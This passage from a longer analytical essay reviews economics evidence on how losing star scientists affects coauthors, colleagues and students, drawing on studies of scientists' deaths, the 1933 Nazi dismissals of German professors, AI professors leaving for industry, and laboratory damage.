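Oettl's findings can be consistent with the average loss in *Superstar Extinction* if many of its 112 stars were generous with their advice, which Azoulay and colleagues didn't measure. Even then, the results would differ, because Azoulay and colleagues found that elite coauthors wrote fewer papers, whereas Oettl found a fall only in quality. If Oettl is right, a university that wants to help its existing staff should consider how candidates treat their colleagues, which can't be judged from a list of publications.

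### Fewer papers or less influential ones?

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell applied the method to inventors, and Khanna and Mohnen used it to study how coauthors' losses depend on the star's characteristics or place in the network of collaborators. Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, re-examined similarity of topic and measured quantity and quality separately.

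Wei Si, of ShanghaiTech University, and Qi Wang looked for life scientists whose publications dropped abruptly from more than 20 a year to fewer than three. They found 102, then searched for obituaries and other records to exclude people who had retired, changed career or died at an advanced age. This left 63 who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008. Their sample contains 9,263 coauthor-star pairs. To exclude the stars' students, Si and Wang required every coauthor to have published something without the star, although a student who had done so would still be included.

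The study measures cognitive distance, meaning a difference in expertise, by comparing the journals in which two people publish. Two journals are close if they cite the same other journals in similar proportions. The distance between two scientists is the average distance between each of one's papers and each of the other's, leaving out joint papers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a star publishes only in journal A, while a coauthor publishes half her papers there and half in journal B, which is 0.8 away from A. The distance between them is (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4. The average pair in the sample was 0.62 apart.

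Si and Wang expect two kinds of loss. Similar coauthors lose ideas that they were well placed to understand, and dissimilar ones lose expertise that they don't have themselves. In their model, the total loss at distance *d* is

L(d) = w_S·(1 − d)^α + w_C·d^β

where w_S and w_C are the weights on the two kinds of loss, and α and β are both greater than 1. If w_S is 0.6, w_C is 0.4 and both exponents are 2, the loss is 0.6 for identical expertise and 0.4 for completely different expertise, but only 0.24 at a distance of 0.6. Si and Wang expect the number of papers to follow this U-shape. For quality they expect w_C to be close to zero, because they think influential work depends on a deep understanding of the star's own subject. In that case the loss simply shrinks with distance.

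They then divided the coauthors into the closest 40%, the most distant 15% and a middle group. The middle group's output did not fall after the star's death. The table gives the change for the other two groups relative to the middle one.

| Outcome | Closest 40% | Most distant 15% |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | −11.1% | −13.5% |
| Papers weighted by journal impact factor | −18.3% | −3.5% (not distinguishable from zero) |
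| Papers in the more-cited half | −13.3% | −9.8% |
| Papers in the most-cited 15% | −10.6% | −3.9% (not distinguishable from zero) |

Si and Wang's results for close coauthors agree well with those of Azoulay and colleagues. After adding back the small change in the middle group, Si and Wang's estimate is that close coauthors' impact-weighted output fell by about 16%, compared with 17% for the coauthors with the most overlap in *Superstar Extinction*. This agreement is encouraging because the two teams used different stars and different measures of topic. For coauthors with less overlap, Azoulay and colleagues still found a fall of about 6%, whereas Si and Wang detected no fall in impact-weighted output beyond the closest group.

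The evidence for a loss of papers among distant coauthors is weaker. Si and Wang chose the boundaries between the groups after inspecting the data, though they report that other boundaries gave similar results. A formal test could not rule out a steady relationship between distance and loss rather than a U-shape. When they estimated the effect for distant coauthors without comparing them to the middle group, they found no clear change ten years after the death.

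Si and Wang also measured distance using citations and reference lists, and those results are harder to interpret. Distant coauthors still published fewer papers, but the extra loss for close coauthors mostly disappeared. They attribute this to these measures sorting people into the wrong groups, and they show that such errors would produce roughly the same pattern. I still find the loss for close coauthors more convincing, mainly because Azoulay and colleagues found it with subject headings.

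The studies also conflict on eminent coauthors. *Superstar Extinction* found no detectable loss among the most distinguished coauthors, but in Si and Wang's data the most-cited tenth lost between 11% and 17% more than other coauthors, depending on the outcome. Si and Wang suspect that the deaths only partly explain this larger loss. They defined the group by its citations up to the year of the death, so it includes people who had just had an unusually good run and whose output would have fallen anyway. Azoulay and colleagues used honours and prestigious awards, which may be less sensitive to a few lucky years, although people tend to win awards after good runs too.

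Si and Wang also suggest why sharing an institution appeared not to matter. Among pairs at the same institution, distant coauthors lost between 28% and 37% relative to the middle group, while close coauthors had no detectable loss. They reason that a star's death frees laboratory space, students and internal funds, and that colleagues in the same specialty are best placed to take them over. Colleagues in other specialties gain less from these resources and may find nobody else on campus with the star's expertise. An average over all local coauthors would then hide two opposite effects.

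This is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only about 190 pairs who shared an institution while working in distant specialties. Si and Wang made 56 comparisons between subgroups, and three were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. They point out that all three involve shared institutions and go in the direction they expected.

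## What happened to doctoral students when German professors were dismissed in 1933?

Doctoral students in mathematics did much worse when the Nazi government dismissed the best professors in their departments. They were less likely to publish their dissertations in leading journals or to become full professors, and their work attracted fewer citations. These students were still in training, unlike the former trainees in the studies of star deaths, who already held faculty posts when the star died. Some of the harm may have come from losing a supervisor, or from changes in where good students chose to study, rather than from the lower quality of the faculty.

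### The law of 7 April 1933

Just over two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service to expel Jews and political opponents from state employment. Most university professors were civil servants, and further ordinances extended the law to lecturers who were not. A decree defined anyone with one Jewish parent or grandparent as "non-Aryan", so some baptised Christians lost their posts too. The government also expelled Communist Party members and could dismiss anyone whose political past cast doubt on their loyalty.

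The law exempted "non-Aryan" civil servants who had held their posts since August 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. Some exempt professors resigned anyway, including Richard von Mises, an applied mathematician in Berlin. The government revoked the exemptions in 1935. By 1939 about a fifth of all German academics had lost their positions, according to *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2023).

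William Beveridge, the director of the London School of Economics, founded a council in 1933 to find posts abroad for dismissed scholars. Americans and émigrés set up similar organisations. Many scholars first took temporary jobs elsewhere in Europe, then had to flee again when Germany invaded. The mathematicians mostly ended up in the United States, England, Turkey and Palestine.

Richard Courant left Göttingen for Cambridge and moved a year later to New York University, where he founded a mathematical institute. He helped the younger mathematician Fritz John get a temporary post at Cambridge and a permanent one in Kentucky, and later brought him to New York. Becker and colleagues found that such contacts helped academics emigrate. For every ten additional ties to colleagues who had emigrated early, an academic was 5 percentage points more likely to have left Germany by 1939. They also found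 that 94% of Jewish academics escaped the Holocaust, a far higher share than among German Jews in general.

The dismissals affected some departments far more than others. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) counted 224 mathematicians with the right to lecture at German universities at the beginning of 1933, and called them all professors for simplicity. By the end of 1934, 41 of them (18%) had lost their posts. They were younger than the colleagues who stayed, averaging 43 years old against 50. They were also much more influential, having produced 47% of the profession's citation-weighted publications between 1925 and 1932.

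| Mathematics department | Professors at the start of 1933 | Dismissed in 1933–34 | Average quality of the faculty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Göttingen | 17 | 10 | Lower |
| Berlin | 13 | 5 | Lower |
| Leipzig | 8 | 2 | Lower |
| Aachen (technical university) | 7 | 3 | Higher |
| Cologne | 6 | 2 | Higher |
| Munich | 9 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Hamburg | 8 | 0 | Unchanged |

The dismissals affected German mathematics departments unevenly. At a banquet in 1934, the education minister asked David Hilbert, Göttingen's most eminent mathematician, how mathematics was doing there without "Jewish influence". Hilbert replied that there was really no mathematics there any more. But 15 of Germany's 33 mathematics departments had lost nobody, and in ten of the other 18, average faculty quality rose because the government had dismissed people with below-average records.

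Most vacancies stayed open for years because suitable candidates were scarce and the states did not want to pay a new professor's salary on top of the dismissed professor's pension. Students who graduated as late as 1938 therefore still had a depleted faculty.

### 690 doctorates

Waldinger used short biographies of all 690 people who earned a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. Renate Tobies had compiled the biographies for the German Mathematical Association. A typical student took courses for four or five years, worked on a dissertation for about three more and graduated at 27. About half also qualified as high school teachers. Because these people finished their careers long ago, Waldinger could follow their achievements over several decades.

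Twenty-five percent of the students who graduated from the ten best departments later became full professors, compared with 12% of the rest. But outstanding students often transferred to Göttingen or Berlin for their doctorates, so we would expect a gap even if the professors there had no effect on them.

Waldinger measured the quality of a department's faculty by giving each professor a score and averaging the scores. To score a professor, he counted the citations that the professor's top-journal articles from 1925 to 1932 received over the next 50 years, then divided by eight to get a yearly average. A professor who wrote two such articles, one with 10 citations and the other with 6, scores (10 + 6)/8 = 2. A department whose three professors score 1, 2 and 3 has a faculty quality of (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2.

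Each professor's score stays fixed at its level before the dismissals, so faculty quality changes only when people leave or arrive. If the government dismisses the professor who scores 3, quality falls to 1.5, and if it dismisses the one who scores 1, quality rises to 2.5. If this department has 60 mathematics students, either dismissal raises the number of students per professor from 20 to 30. Waldinger could try to separate the effect of having worse professors from the effect of having fewer because all of these departments lost staff, but quality fell in some and rose in others.

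He related each student's later success to both:

Outcome_idt = β₁ + β₂·Q_dt + β₃·R_dt + β₄·Female_i + β₅·Foreign_i + C_t + D_d + e_idt

Here i is a student who graduates from department d in year t, Q is faculty quality, R is the number of students per professor, and e is chance. To calculate R, Waldinger counted all the department's mathematics students, most of whom were training to be teachers, because the number of doctoral students might depend on faculty quality.

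D_d is a department fixed effect, a separate constant for each department that accounts for any permanent advantage, such as Göttingen's reputation. C_t is a cohort fixed effect, which does the same for anything that affected all students who graduated in a given year. Including both makes this a form of difference-in-differences, which compares the change in students' results at Göttingen with the change at Hamburg. Waldinger reports that departments with and without dismissals followed the same trends until 1933.

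However, a department in decline might lose good professors and good students at the same time. Waldinger therefore used the dismissals as instrumental variables, as he had in his study of peer effects. His instrument for faculty quality (Q) was the amount by which the dismissals had reduced it, and his instrument for the student-faculty ratio (R) was the amount by which they had increased it.

### The effect of a better faculty

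The table shows how much a student's prospects changed when faculty quality was one standard deviation higher. (A standard deviation measures how far departments typically are from the average.)

| Outcome | Average for all 690 students | Effect of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
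| Received at least one citation in their career | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Citations over a career | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each effect is very large, at a little more than half the average. An effect of that size would mean that 37 students in 100 published in a top journal instead of 24. The result for receiving any citations at all is useful because a few famous people can dominate the average number of citations but can't much change the share of students with at least one. Only 9% of the students received more than 25 citations in their careers, so a handful of extra successes at one university could have produced the effect of 6.3 citations.

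As with the star deaths, these figures mostly measure the harm from losing good people, and the gain from hiring them may be different.

The number of professors seems to have mattered less than their quality. Waldinger told Times Higher Education (*A lesson from history*, 2010) that he had ruled out that the harm came only from fewer professors and higher student-teacher ratios. He concluded that governments should concentrate doctoral training in large programmes at a few excellent universities.

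That conclusion is reasonable if it means sending more students to the best professors. Suppose two departments have ten doctoral students each, with a faculty quality of 4 in one and 2 in the other. The average student's faculty quality is 3. If five students move to the better department, the average rises to 3.5. But if the students stay and the two equal-sized departments swap professors, the average remains 3, as in the linear model of peer effects. Waldinger's estimates therefore support moving students towards good professors more than they support gathering good professors together. Even moving students helps only if crowding does little harm, and crowding might do more harm in programmes much larger than those in 1930s Germany.

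### Lost supervisors

The estimates are harder to interpret for students who had already started their dissertations in 1933, because a student might have been better off with a mediocre supervisor throughout than with an excellent one who was dismissed halfway. Students whose supervisor was dismissed lost the person who knew their project best and would have written their reference letters. Almost all the dismissed professors emigrated quickly, and the few who stayed could no longer use university resources, so they could hardly keep supervising unofficially.

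Waldinger's finding that faculty quality mattered more than numbers is evidence that disruption of this kind doesn't explain everything. If it did, students would have done worse wherever professors were dismissed, even in the ten departments where average quality rose, and the harm would have depended mainly on the number of dismissals. The evidence isn't conclusive, because eminent professors probably attracted more doctoral students, so one dismissal at Göttingen might have interrupted many more dissertations than one at Aachen.

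Graduation dates should help separate the effect of losing a supervisor from that of studying under a weaker faculty. A dissertation took about three years, so most students who graduated in 1934 or 1935 had started before the dismissals, while most who graduated in 1937 or 1938 had started afterwards. The later graduates studied under a weaker faculty but seldom lost a supervisor. The figures in the table combine both groups.

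The new government also imposed other policies on students. It set a quota of 15,000 new students for the summer of 1934, although fewer than 12,000 enrolled, and restricted women to 10% of the intake. These measures applied everywhere, so the cohort fixed effects should account for them, but not for local turmoil. Students boycotted the classes of Jewish academics, and there was some violence, presumably more at universities that employed many Jewish professors. If that interfered with students' work, Waldinger's estimates would include the harm in the effect of losing good professors.

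A candidate whose supervisor was a Jewish émigré may also have had trouble getting a chair in Nazi Germany, however good their training was. Citations are less affected by this problem, because Waldinger counted them up to the present and included those from foreign journals. Still, a mathematician who never gets a university post has less time to write papers.

### Changes in who the students were

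Jewish students faced discrimination almost as soon as their professors did. On 25 April 1933 the government limited them to 1.5% of new students and 5% of all students at any university. The 5% limit had no direct effect because no department exceeded it under the official definition. Many Jewish students nevertheless gave up their studies or fled. From April 1937 Jewish students could no longer obtain doctorates. If the most talented Jewish students had gathered around Jewish professors in Göttingen and Berlin, their departure would have lowered those departments' results even if the remaining students did as well as before.

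Waldinger's data did not record religion, so he counted every student who emigrated between 1933 and 1945 as Jewish. He estimated that the later cohorts were missing only about four Jewish doctoral students a year. When he excluded all Jewish students from the analysis, before and after 1933, the results did not change. Emigration is an imperfect guide to who was Jewish, but with so few students missing, their absence is unlikely to account for much of the effect.

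The dismissals may have changed where other students chose to study, which is a more serious concern. The average student in the sample had changed universities once, and about 30% had done so at least twice. After 1933, an ambitious student in a provincial department had much less reason to transfer to Göttingen.

If half of Göttingen's doctoral students had started there and had a 20% chance of publishing in a top journal, and the other half had transferred in and had a 50% chance, the department's success rate would be 35%. If students stopped transferring in, the rate would fall to 20%, even if the professors had no influence on anyone. The students who no longer transferred would also raise the success rate at universities that had lost no professors, widening the gap between those universities and Göttingen.

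Selection could explain part of the effect of faculty quality, though it would have to be very strong to explain all of it. Students who graduated in 1938 had entered university in 1930 on average, so the dismissals can't have affected their decision to study mathematics. Waldinger also allowed for the occupation of the student's father in some of his calculations, but this is a weak indicator of mathematical talent and was missing for about 30% of the students.

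Waldinger found no comparable effect of local colleagues on established professors. He argues that a department matters more to young researchers because they don't yet have a professional network outside it. In Clarivate's *Web of Science Backfiles Illuminate a Dark Past*, an article based on an interview with him, he also mentions research on teams of inventors, where the youngest members suffered most when a star was lost. These results are consistent with the findings on star deaths, after which coauthors who had recently finished their training lost the most.

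### AI professors who left for industry

More recently, many professors voluntarily left their universities or went part-time as technology companies began to compete for experts in artificial intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton joined Google, for example, and Yann LeCun joined Facebook. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, identified 211 such departures between 2004 and 2018. Of these professors, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded startups.

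Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin examined whether students at the affected universities went on to found fewer AI companies. Their sample included 504 founders who graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018. For each graduation year, they looked separately at professors who had left four to six years earlier and those who had left one to three years earlier.

When departures of tenured professors four to six years before graduation were one standard deviation higher, nearly 5% fewer graduates founded AI companies. The companies they founded raised about 20% less early funding, a difference of $1.66 million. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect, and neither did departures of professors without tenure. The drop in founders was largest among students with master's degrees or doctorates, and after the departure of professors who worked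 on deep learning or belonged to top-ten computer science departments.

The German dismissals leave open whether losing a professor harms students only by interrupting their projects. According to Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, the effect of a departure was strongest among students who enrolled after the professor had gone. Most students who graduated four to six years after a departure had never met the professor, so interrupted projects can't explain the effect on them. Gofman and Jin conclude that these students had less opportunity to acquire specialised knowledge. Students who had overlapped with the professor may have learned enough before the departure.

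The weakness of the study is that these professors chose to leave. A company might recruit from a university whose students were also changing, or departures might reflect conditions in the local economy. Gofman and Jin tested several of these possibilities:

- If conditions in the university's city were responsible, founders who stayed there should have been the most affected. In fact, 87% of founders had set up their companies in other cities, and the effect was larger for them.
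- If the whole university was in decline, its graduates should also have founded fewer companies in other areas of information technology. They didn't.
- If professors had taken their best students with them, departures shortly before graduation should have had the largest effect, but those had no detectable effect.
- If the best students had gone elsewhere, fewer winners of prestigious AI fellowships should have enrolled in the affected doctoral programmes. Gofman and Jin found no sign of this.

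The test of student quality matters most here, but it is incomplete because fellowship committees choose promising researchers, who may not be the people most likely to start companies. A student who hoped to found an AI company could have enrolled at another university after noticing that the relevant professors had left. That would explain why earlier departures mattered more than later ones. The other university would then have gained a founder, so the total number of AI companies might not have changed.

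Startups are also a poor measure of scientific output, because a graduate who joins an industrial laboratory may learn and discover as much as one who founds a company. At most, the study suggests that students lose knowledge when professors leave. Students at universities that keep their staff may also lose some knowledge, since *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (2026) reports that researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. If students everywhere have fewer papers to learn from, a comparison between universities will miss the resulting loss.

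### Students who can't choose their professors

Randomly assigning students to professors is the surest way to rule out selection. Doctoral programmes seldom do this, since students and supervisors usually choose each other, but the United States Air Force Academy does it for undergraduates in compulsory courses. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used this random assignment to compare students who took the same introductory course with different professors. The students then had to take the same follow-on courses, so Carrell and West could also see whether an advantage lasted.

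Researchers found that professors significantly affected students' results in the introductory course and in later ones, but the effects varied widely by subject. In mathematics and science, students whose professors were more experienced or held higher academic rank did worse in the introductory course but better in the follow-on courses. In the humanities, professors' rank and experience made almost no difference.

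This is good evidence that who teaches a student can matter in itself. It only weakly supports Waldinger's larger estimates, because teaching a compulsory course to undergraduates is very different from supervising a dissertation. A supervisor also helps choose the research problem and introduces the student to other researchers, neither of which would affect an undergraduate's grades.

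## Did the German scientists who stayed become less productive?

Established scientists seem to have suffered much less from the dismissals than doctoral students did. Physicists, chemists and mathematicians in departments that lost eminent colleagues in 1933 and 1934 went on publishing about as much as those in departments that lost nobody. Waldinger concluded in the final version of *Peer Effects in Science* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2012) that even very good scientists had no effect on the productivity of their local peers. The evidence is fairly strong for chemists but weak for mathematicians.

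### Following the scientists who stayed

Waldinger used German university calendars, which listed every scientist's lectures, to reconstruct all the physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at 33 universities from 1925 to 1938. He followed more than 800 scientists who kept their posts, again counting their papers in leading journals and the citations to them. In the years before the dismissals, the average physicist published 0.47 such papers a year, the average chemist 1.69 and the average mathematician 0.33.

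Göttingen, which lost most of its mathematicians, also lost 9 of its 21 physicists but none of its chemists. Waldinger related each remaining scientist's output to the quality and number of colleagues in the same department:

P_iut = β₁ + β₂·Q_u,t−1 + β₃·N_u,t−1 + A_it + Y_t + I_i + e_iut

P is the output of scientist i at university u in year t, Q is the average quality of the scientist's colleagues, and N is the number of colleagues. A controls for age, Y for anything that affected all of Germany in a given year, and I for the scientist's permanent ability. e is random error.

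Q is based on the same kind of fixed score for each colleague as in the study of students: average citation-weighted publications per year. Waldinger used a scientist's colleagues from the year before publication because physics papers appeared quickly. Heisenberg, for example, worked with Bohr in Copenhagen in 1926 and published the uncertainty principle in 1927.

He again used the dismissals as instruments for both quality and number. The year term Y means he compared departments with one another, so he couldn't detect a loss they all shared. He stresses that the dismissals did damage German science as a whole.

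### What the null result rules out

A statistically insignificant estimate can still be consistent with a real effect, so the upper end of its confidence interval matters more than the lack of significance. A review by Yuki Onozuka (小野塚, 2012) of Hitotsubashi University, *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* ("Peer effects between researchers within university departments"), reprints the main estimates from the published article. The estimated effect of colleagues' quality on physicists' output is −0.054 papers a year for each extra point of quality, with a standard error of 0.035. The upper end of the 95% interval is −0.054 + 1.96 × 0.035 = 0.015.

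The last column of this table converts the upper ends into the largest loss consistent with the data if the average quality of a scientist's colleagues fell by a fifth. The loss is given as a percentage of the average scientist's output.

| Field and outcome | Effect of one extra point of quality | 95% interval | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, papers | −0.054 | −0.123 to 0.015 | 3% |
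| Physics, citation-weighted | −0.488 | −1.46 to 0.48 | 10% |
| Chemistry, papers | −0.010 | −0.039 to 0.019 | 4% |
| Chemistry, citation-weighted | −0.342 | −0.86 to 0.18 | 4% |
| Mathematics, papers | −0.022 | −0.073 to 0.029 | 3% |
| Mathematics, citation-weighted | 0.318 | −0.20 to 0.83 | 17% |

None of the six estimates is distinguishable from zero. Five are negative, which would mean, if the effect were real, that better colleagues made scientists slightly less productive.

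Losing a Nobel laureate would lower an average physics department's average score by about one fifth. The department had 13.2 members with an average score of 5.06, and the average laureate scored 17.22, so the average without the laureate would be (13.2 × 5.06 − 17.22)/12.2 = 4.06. The remaining physicists would write at most 3% fewer papers, but their citation-weighted output could fall by as much as 10%. That is more than the 8% that coauthors lost when a star died, so the physics results alone can't show that a star in the same department matters less than a star coauthor.

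The average mathematics department had only about seven mathematicians, so losing a leading one would lower average quality by much more than a fifth. In the 2009 draft, Waldinger calculated that losing one of the 20 best mathematicians could reduce each remaining colleague's output by up to 0.054 papers a year. He treats this as a small effect, but it is 16% of the average mathematician's output.

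These limits also leave out the effect of having one fewer colleague when a department loses a star. All six published estimates for the number of colleagues are positive, although again none is significant. The chemistry estimate is closest to significance, at 0.019 papers a year for each additional colleague (about 1% of average output), with a standard error of 0.010. In the 2009 draft, the loss of one colleague could by itself reduce a physicist's output by up to 0.06 papers a year, or 13%.

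One result in the draft's appendix contradicts the general finding. Using a model designed for counts, Waldinger found a significant drop of about 16% in the number of papers mathematicians published for each colleague the government had dismissed. This was the only significant estimate of the twelve in that set with department fixed effects, so it could easily be due to chance, but it is another reason for caution about mathematics.

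### Too few close colleagues

In the draft, Waldinger repeated the analysis with only people in the same department and specialty as peers, because an experimental physicist might learn from other experimentalists and hardly notice the theorists. He again found no effect. The data excluded gains larger than 0.03 papers a year per point of quality in physics and 0.007 in chemistry.

This is still compatible with a large effect in physics, because each specialty had only 3.5 researchers per department on average, so losing one could greatly change the group's average quality. Suppose a physicist has three fellow specialists who score 17, 2 and 2. If the first is dismissed, their average falls from 7 to 2. At the upper limit of 0.03 papers a year per point, the physicist would publish 0.15 fewer papers a year, nearly a third of average output.

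The specialties were also broad. Almost half of all physicists counted as experimentalists, and two experimentalists might have had little to discuss about their work. The estimate for mathematicians was too imprecise to be useful, because most of them worked in several fields. Its standard error was 7.5 papers a year, more than twenty times what the average mathematician published.

### Could something have hidden a loss?

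Extra teaching and local turmoil would have exaggerated any loss of productivity, so they can't easily explain the null result. Gains from the dismissals are a more serious concern because they could have hidden a loss. Promotions didn't depend on the dismissals, but a scientist who lost a brilliant colleague might have inherited the colleague's laboratory or grants.

Waldinger checked for extra grants by comparing lists of scientists who received money from Germany's main research fund in 1928/29 and 1937/38. The fund didn't compensate the depleted departments, and physicists who had lost good colleagues were less likely to receive a grant than before. The lists don't give amounts, however, so he couldn't tell whether some grants had become larger.

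He also considered political favours, since the 839 professors who signed a public declaration of support for Hitler in November 1933 might have expected privileges in return. Signatories were no more common in departments with dismissals than in those without.

To test whether scientists gained from vacated laboratories, Waldinger looked separately at theoretical physicists, who didn't need laboratories. They showed no loss either, but there were only 50 of them, and the interval includes a loss of 0.14 papers a year per point of quality, or 30% of the average physicist's output. The results for mathematicians, who also didn't need laboratories, are imprecise too. Inherited equipment could therefore still have hidden a moderate loss among experimentalists and chemists.

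Another problem is that Waldinger stopped in 1938 because of the war, so the study covers only five years after the first dismissals. If the loss of a colleague takes as long to show as the loss of a star coauthor did, Waldinger saw only the beginning of the effect. Onozuka reports that the published article acknowledges this limitation. Waldinger did leave out 1933 and 1934 to check whether early confusion had obscured an effect, and again found none, but this check can't show what would have happened in the 1940s.

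The output data are also noisy, especially in physics. Most physicists published nothing in the selected journals in a typical year. In the 2009 draft, Waldinger had to leave out the *Zeitschrift für Physik*, one of the most important physics journals of the time, because his database contained no articles from it after 1927. The journal printed about 700 papers in 1930, about 420 of them by authors from Germany. By comparison, 287 physicists averaging 0.47 papers a year published only about 135 papers a year in the journals he counted. If physicists in depleted departments began to publish less in the *Zeitschrift*, he would have missed it.

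Random errors in counting a scientist's own papers widen the confidence interval but don't push the estimate towards zero. The intervals in the table already reflect this noise, so the chemistry result remains informative. The missing journal is a more serious problem. It could bias the estimate, because any change in how often physicists published there could depend on whom they had lost.

### The missing coauthor result

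Early drafts of the paper also included estimates of how losing a coauthor affected productivity. Waldinger reported in 2008 that scientists who lost a coauthor of average quality became 12.5% less productive in physics and 16.5% less productive in chemistry. The 2009 draft rounds the physics figure to 13%. Most of these coauthors worked in other departments. Waldinger made no estimate for mathematics because only one remaining mathematician had lost a coauthor.

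The percentages come from a regression on the quality of the dismissed coauthors. In physics the coefficient was −0.128, so a physicist's citation-weighted output fell by 0.128 for each point of a lost coauthor's quality. If the physicist and the lost coauthor both score the average of 5.1, the loss is 0.128 × 5.1 = 0.65, or 13% of 5.1. But this calculation ignores the regression's separate coefficient on the number of coauthors lost, which for physics was +8.4 with a standard error of 8.6. Including it would turn the loss of an average coauthor into a gain, though the estimate is far too imprecise to support that conclusion. The draft's evidence that losing an excellent coauthor was worse than losing a mediocre one is therefore stronger than its evidence of how much an average coauthor was worth.

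Only scientists who had written with the dismissed coauthor within about the last four years became detectably less productive. In the study of star deaths, by contrast, recent coauthors didn't lose clearly more than others. Waldinger also found a loss when he excluded papers written with the dismissed coauthor, which suggests that coauthors helped with each other's separate work. In chemistry, however, excluding these papers increased the estimated loss from 0.163 to 0.286 per point of quality. That is odd, because the collaborations had almost completely stopped, so excluding the joint papers should have made the loss smaller. The chemists' output had also been declining slightly before the dismissals.

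The coauthor estimates appear to have been dropped from the published article. Its abstract mentions only local colleagues, and Onozuka, who discusses the article's results, cites Azoulay and colleagues for evidence on coauthors. Their study of the deaths of star scientists is now the stronger evidence that losing a coauthor does harm.

The contrast between coauthors and local colleagues also appears outside Germany. A VoxEU article on the emigration of Soviet mathematicians reports that those who stayed were unaffected by losing colleagues at their own institution but suffered when they lost excellent coauthors. Onozuka suggests that the strength of a relationship matters more than distance. In Waldinger's data, only about 4% of physicists' papers and 5% of chemists' papers had a coauthor on the faculty of the same university, so most local colleagues were not close collaborators.

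Waldinger also suggests that German scientists met so often that location mattered little to established researchers. When Bohr lectured in Göttingen for two weeks in 1922, for example, Sommerfeld came from Munich and Pauli from Copenhagen. In the 2009 draft, Waldinger concluded that governments should fund conferences and collaboration between departments instead of moving established researchers closer together. His results give some support to the advice against moving researchers, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a government gathers researchers who want to work together.

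### Peer effects among French academics

Modern evidence from France gives more support for local peer effects. A national contest determined where researchers worked, and Bosquet, Combes and colleagues (2022), in *Peer Effects in Academic Research*, used it as an instrument for who each researcher's colleagues were. They found peer effects when they used specialty, gender and age to define narrowly both the researchers who produce spillovers and those who benefit from them. The effects extended beyond formal coauthorship. Men benefited substantially from other men, while the effects for every other combination of genders were about half as large.

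This may be consistent with Waldinger's findings. If losing a colleague reduces a close associate's output by 20%, but only one scientist in ten is a close associate, the average loss across the department is 2%. Every interval in the table above includes a loss of that size. Waldinger divided departments by specialty, but his categories were broad, and he didn't match scientists to colleagues of a similar age within them.

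Dividing researchers by specialty, gender and age creates many possible pairs of senders and receivers, and the more pairs economists examine, the more likely they are to find an effect by chance. The French result would be more convincing if the same pairs mattered in another country.

Bosquet and colleagues also found that part of the effect came from researchers switching fields. The German dismissals were badly suited to detecting this benefit, because a chemist who had moved into a brilliant colleague's field in 1930 could still work in it after 1933, even if the colleague had left for London.

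## Does a department gain more from a star than the star's own work?

A department usually gains more from a star than the star's own papers, mainly because better scientists join afterwards. The scientists who were already there seem to gain little on average. Science as a whole gains less than the department does, since many recruits would have done research somewhere else.

### Dismissals and bombs

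The German scientists who kept their posts during the dismissals of 1933 seem to have gone on publishing much as they would have anyway, but their departments declined. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the effects of losing scientists to the dismissals with those of losing buildings to Allied bombing in the Second World War. He followed science departments until 1980, by which time nearly all their 1933 staff had retired.

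When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and stayed lower. The same percentage loss of buildings lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. Göttingen's mathematics department lost 10 of its 17 members. If the effect of losing scientists grows in proportion to the loss, its output would have fallen by about 1.2 standard deviations.

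This doesn't mean people are four times as valuable as buildings, because a tenth of the staff and a tenth of the floor space don't cost the same to replace. The dismissed scientists were also unusually good, so a department that lost 10% of its people often lost much more than 10% of its talent.

A department's output falls when a productive member leaves, even if nobody else is affected, but the loss ends if the university then hires somebody equally good. A scientist who was 30 in 1933 would have been 77 in 1980, so a gap that lasted until 1980 must have come mostly from the people departments hired in the meantime. Waldinger found that these later hires were worse. Dismissing stars did much more damage than dismissing other scientists, which he attributes to the stars' importance in attracting other successful scientists.

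Poor appointments can lead to more poor appointments in this way. Suppose a department's staff is 20% worse than before, and each generation attracts successors who make up only a fifth of the shortfall. The first generation of successors is 16% worse than the original staff, and the third is still about 10% worse.

An earlier draft of Waldinger's paper estimated that the dismissals reduced German science's output by 9,576 papers in leading journals. The dismissed scientists themselves wrote 1,181. The two numbers aren't comparable, because the larger one counts losses up to 1980. Most of the dismissed scientists would have retired well before then, so that number also includes the shortfall among their successors, and their successors' successors. The gap therefore doesn't show that each paper by a dismissed scientist would have led to seven more by other people.

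The larger figure may also count some losses twice, because Waldinger's estimates come from comparing departments. Suppose Göttingen would have hired somebody who writes 3 papers a year, and Munich somebody who writes 1. After the dismissals, the better candidate chooses Munich and the other goes to Göttingen. Göttingen produces 2 fewer papers a year and Munich 2 more, so the difference between them changes by 4, although Germany loses no papers. The totals are good evidence that universities failed to replace the people they lost, but we can't use them to calculate how many papers one star adds to a country.

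### Laboratories that burned

Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, followed individual scientists and found that losing laboratory equipment or materials did lasting damage, even though the bombed departments had recovered. They collected 102 events that caused such losses between 1980 and 2012, including fires, natural disasters, technical failures and vandalism, and left out any in which scientists were casualties. They matched the head of each damaged laboratory to a similar scientist elsewhere, for a total of 488 people.

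The heads of damaged laboratories published 16% fewer papers, or 18% fewer when weighted by impact, and showed no sign of recovery 20 years later. This drop is about twice as large as the one among coauthors after a star died, although many of those coauthors had only loose ties to the star. Scientists with undamaged laboratories in the same department were virtually unaffected, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the result.

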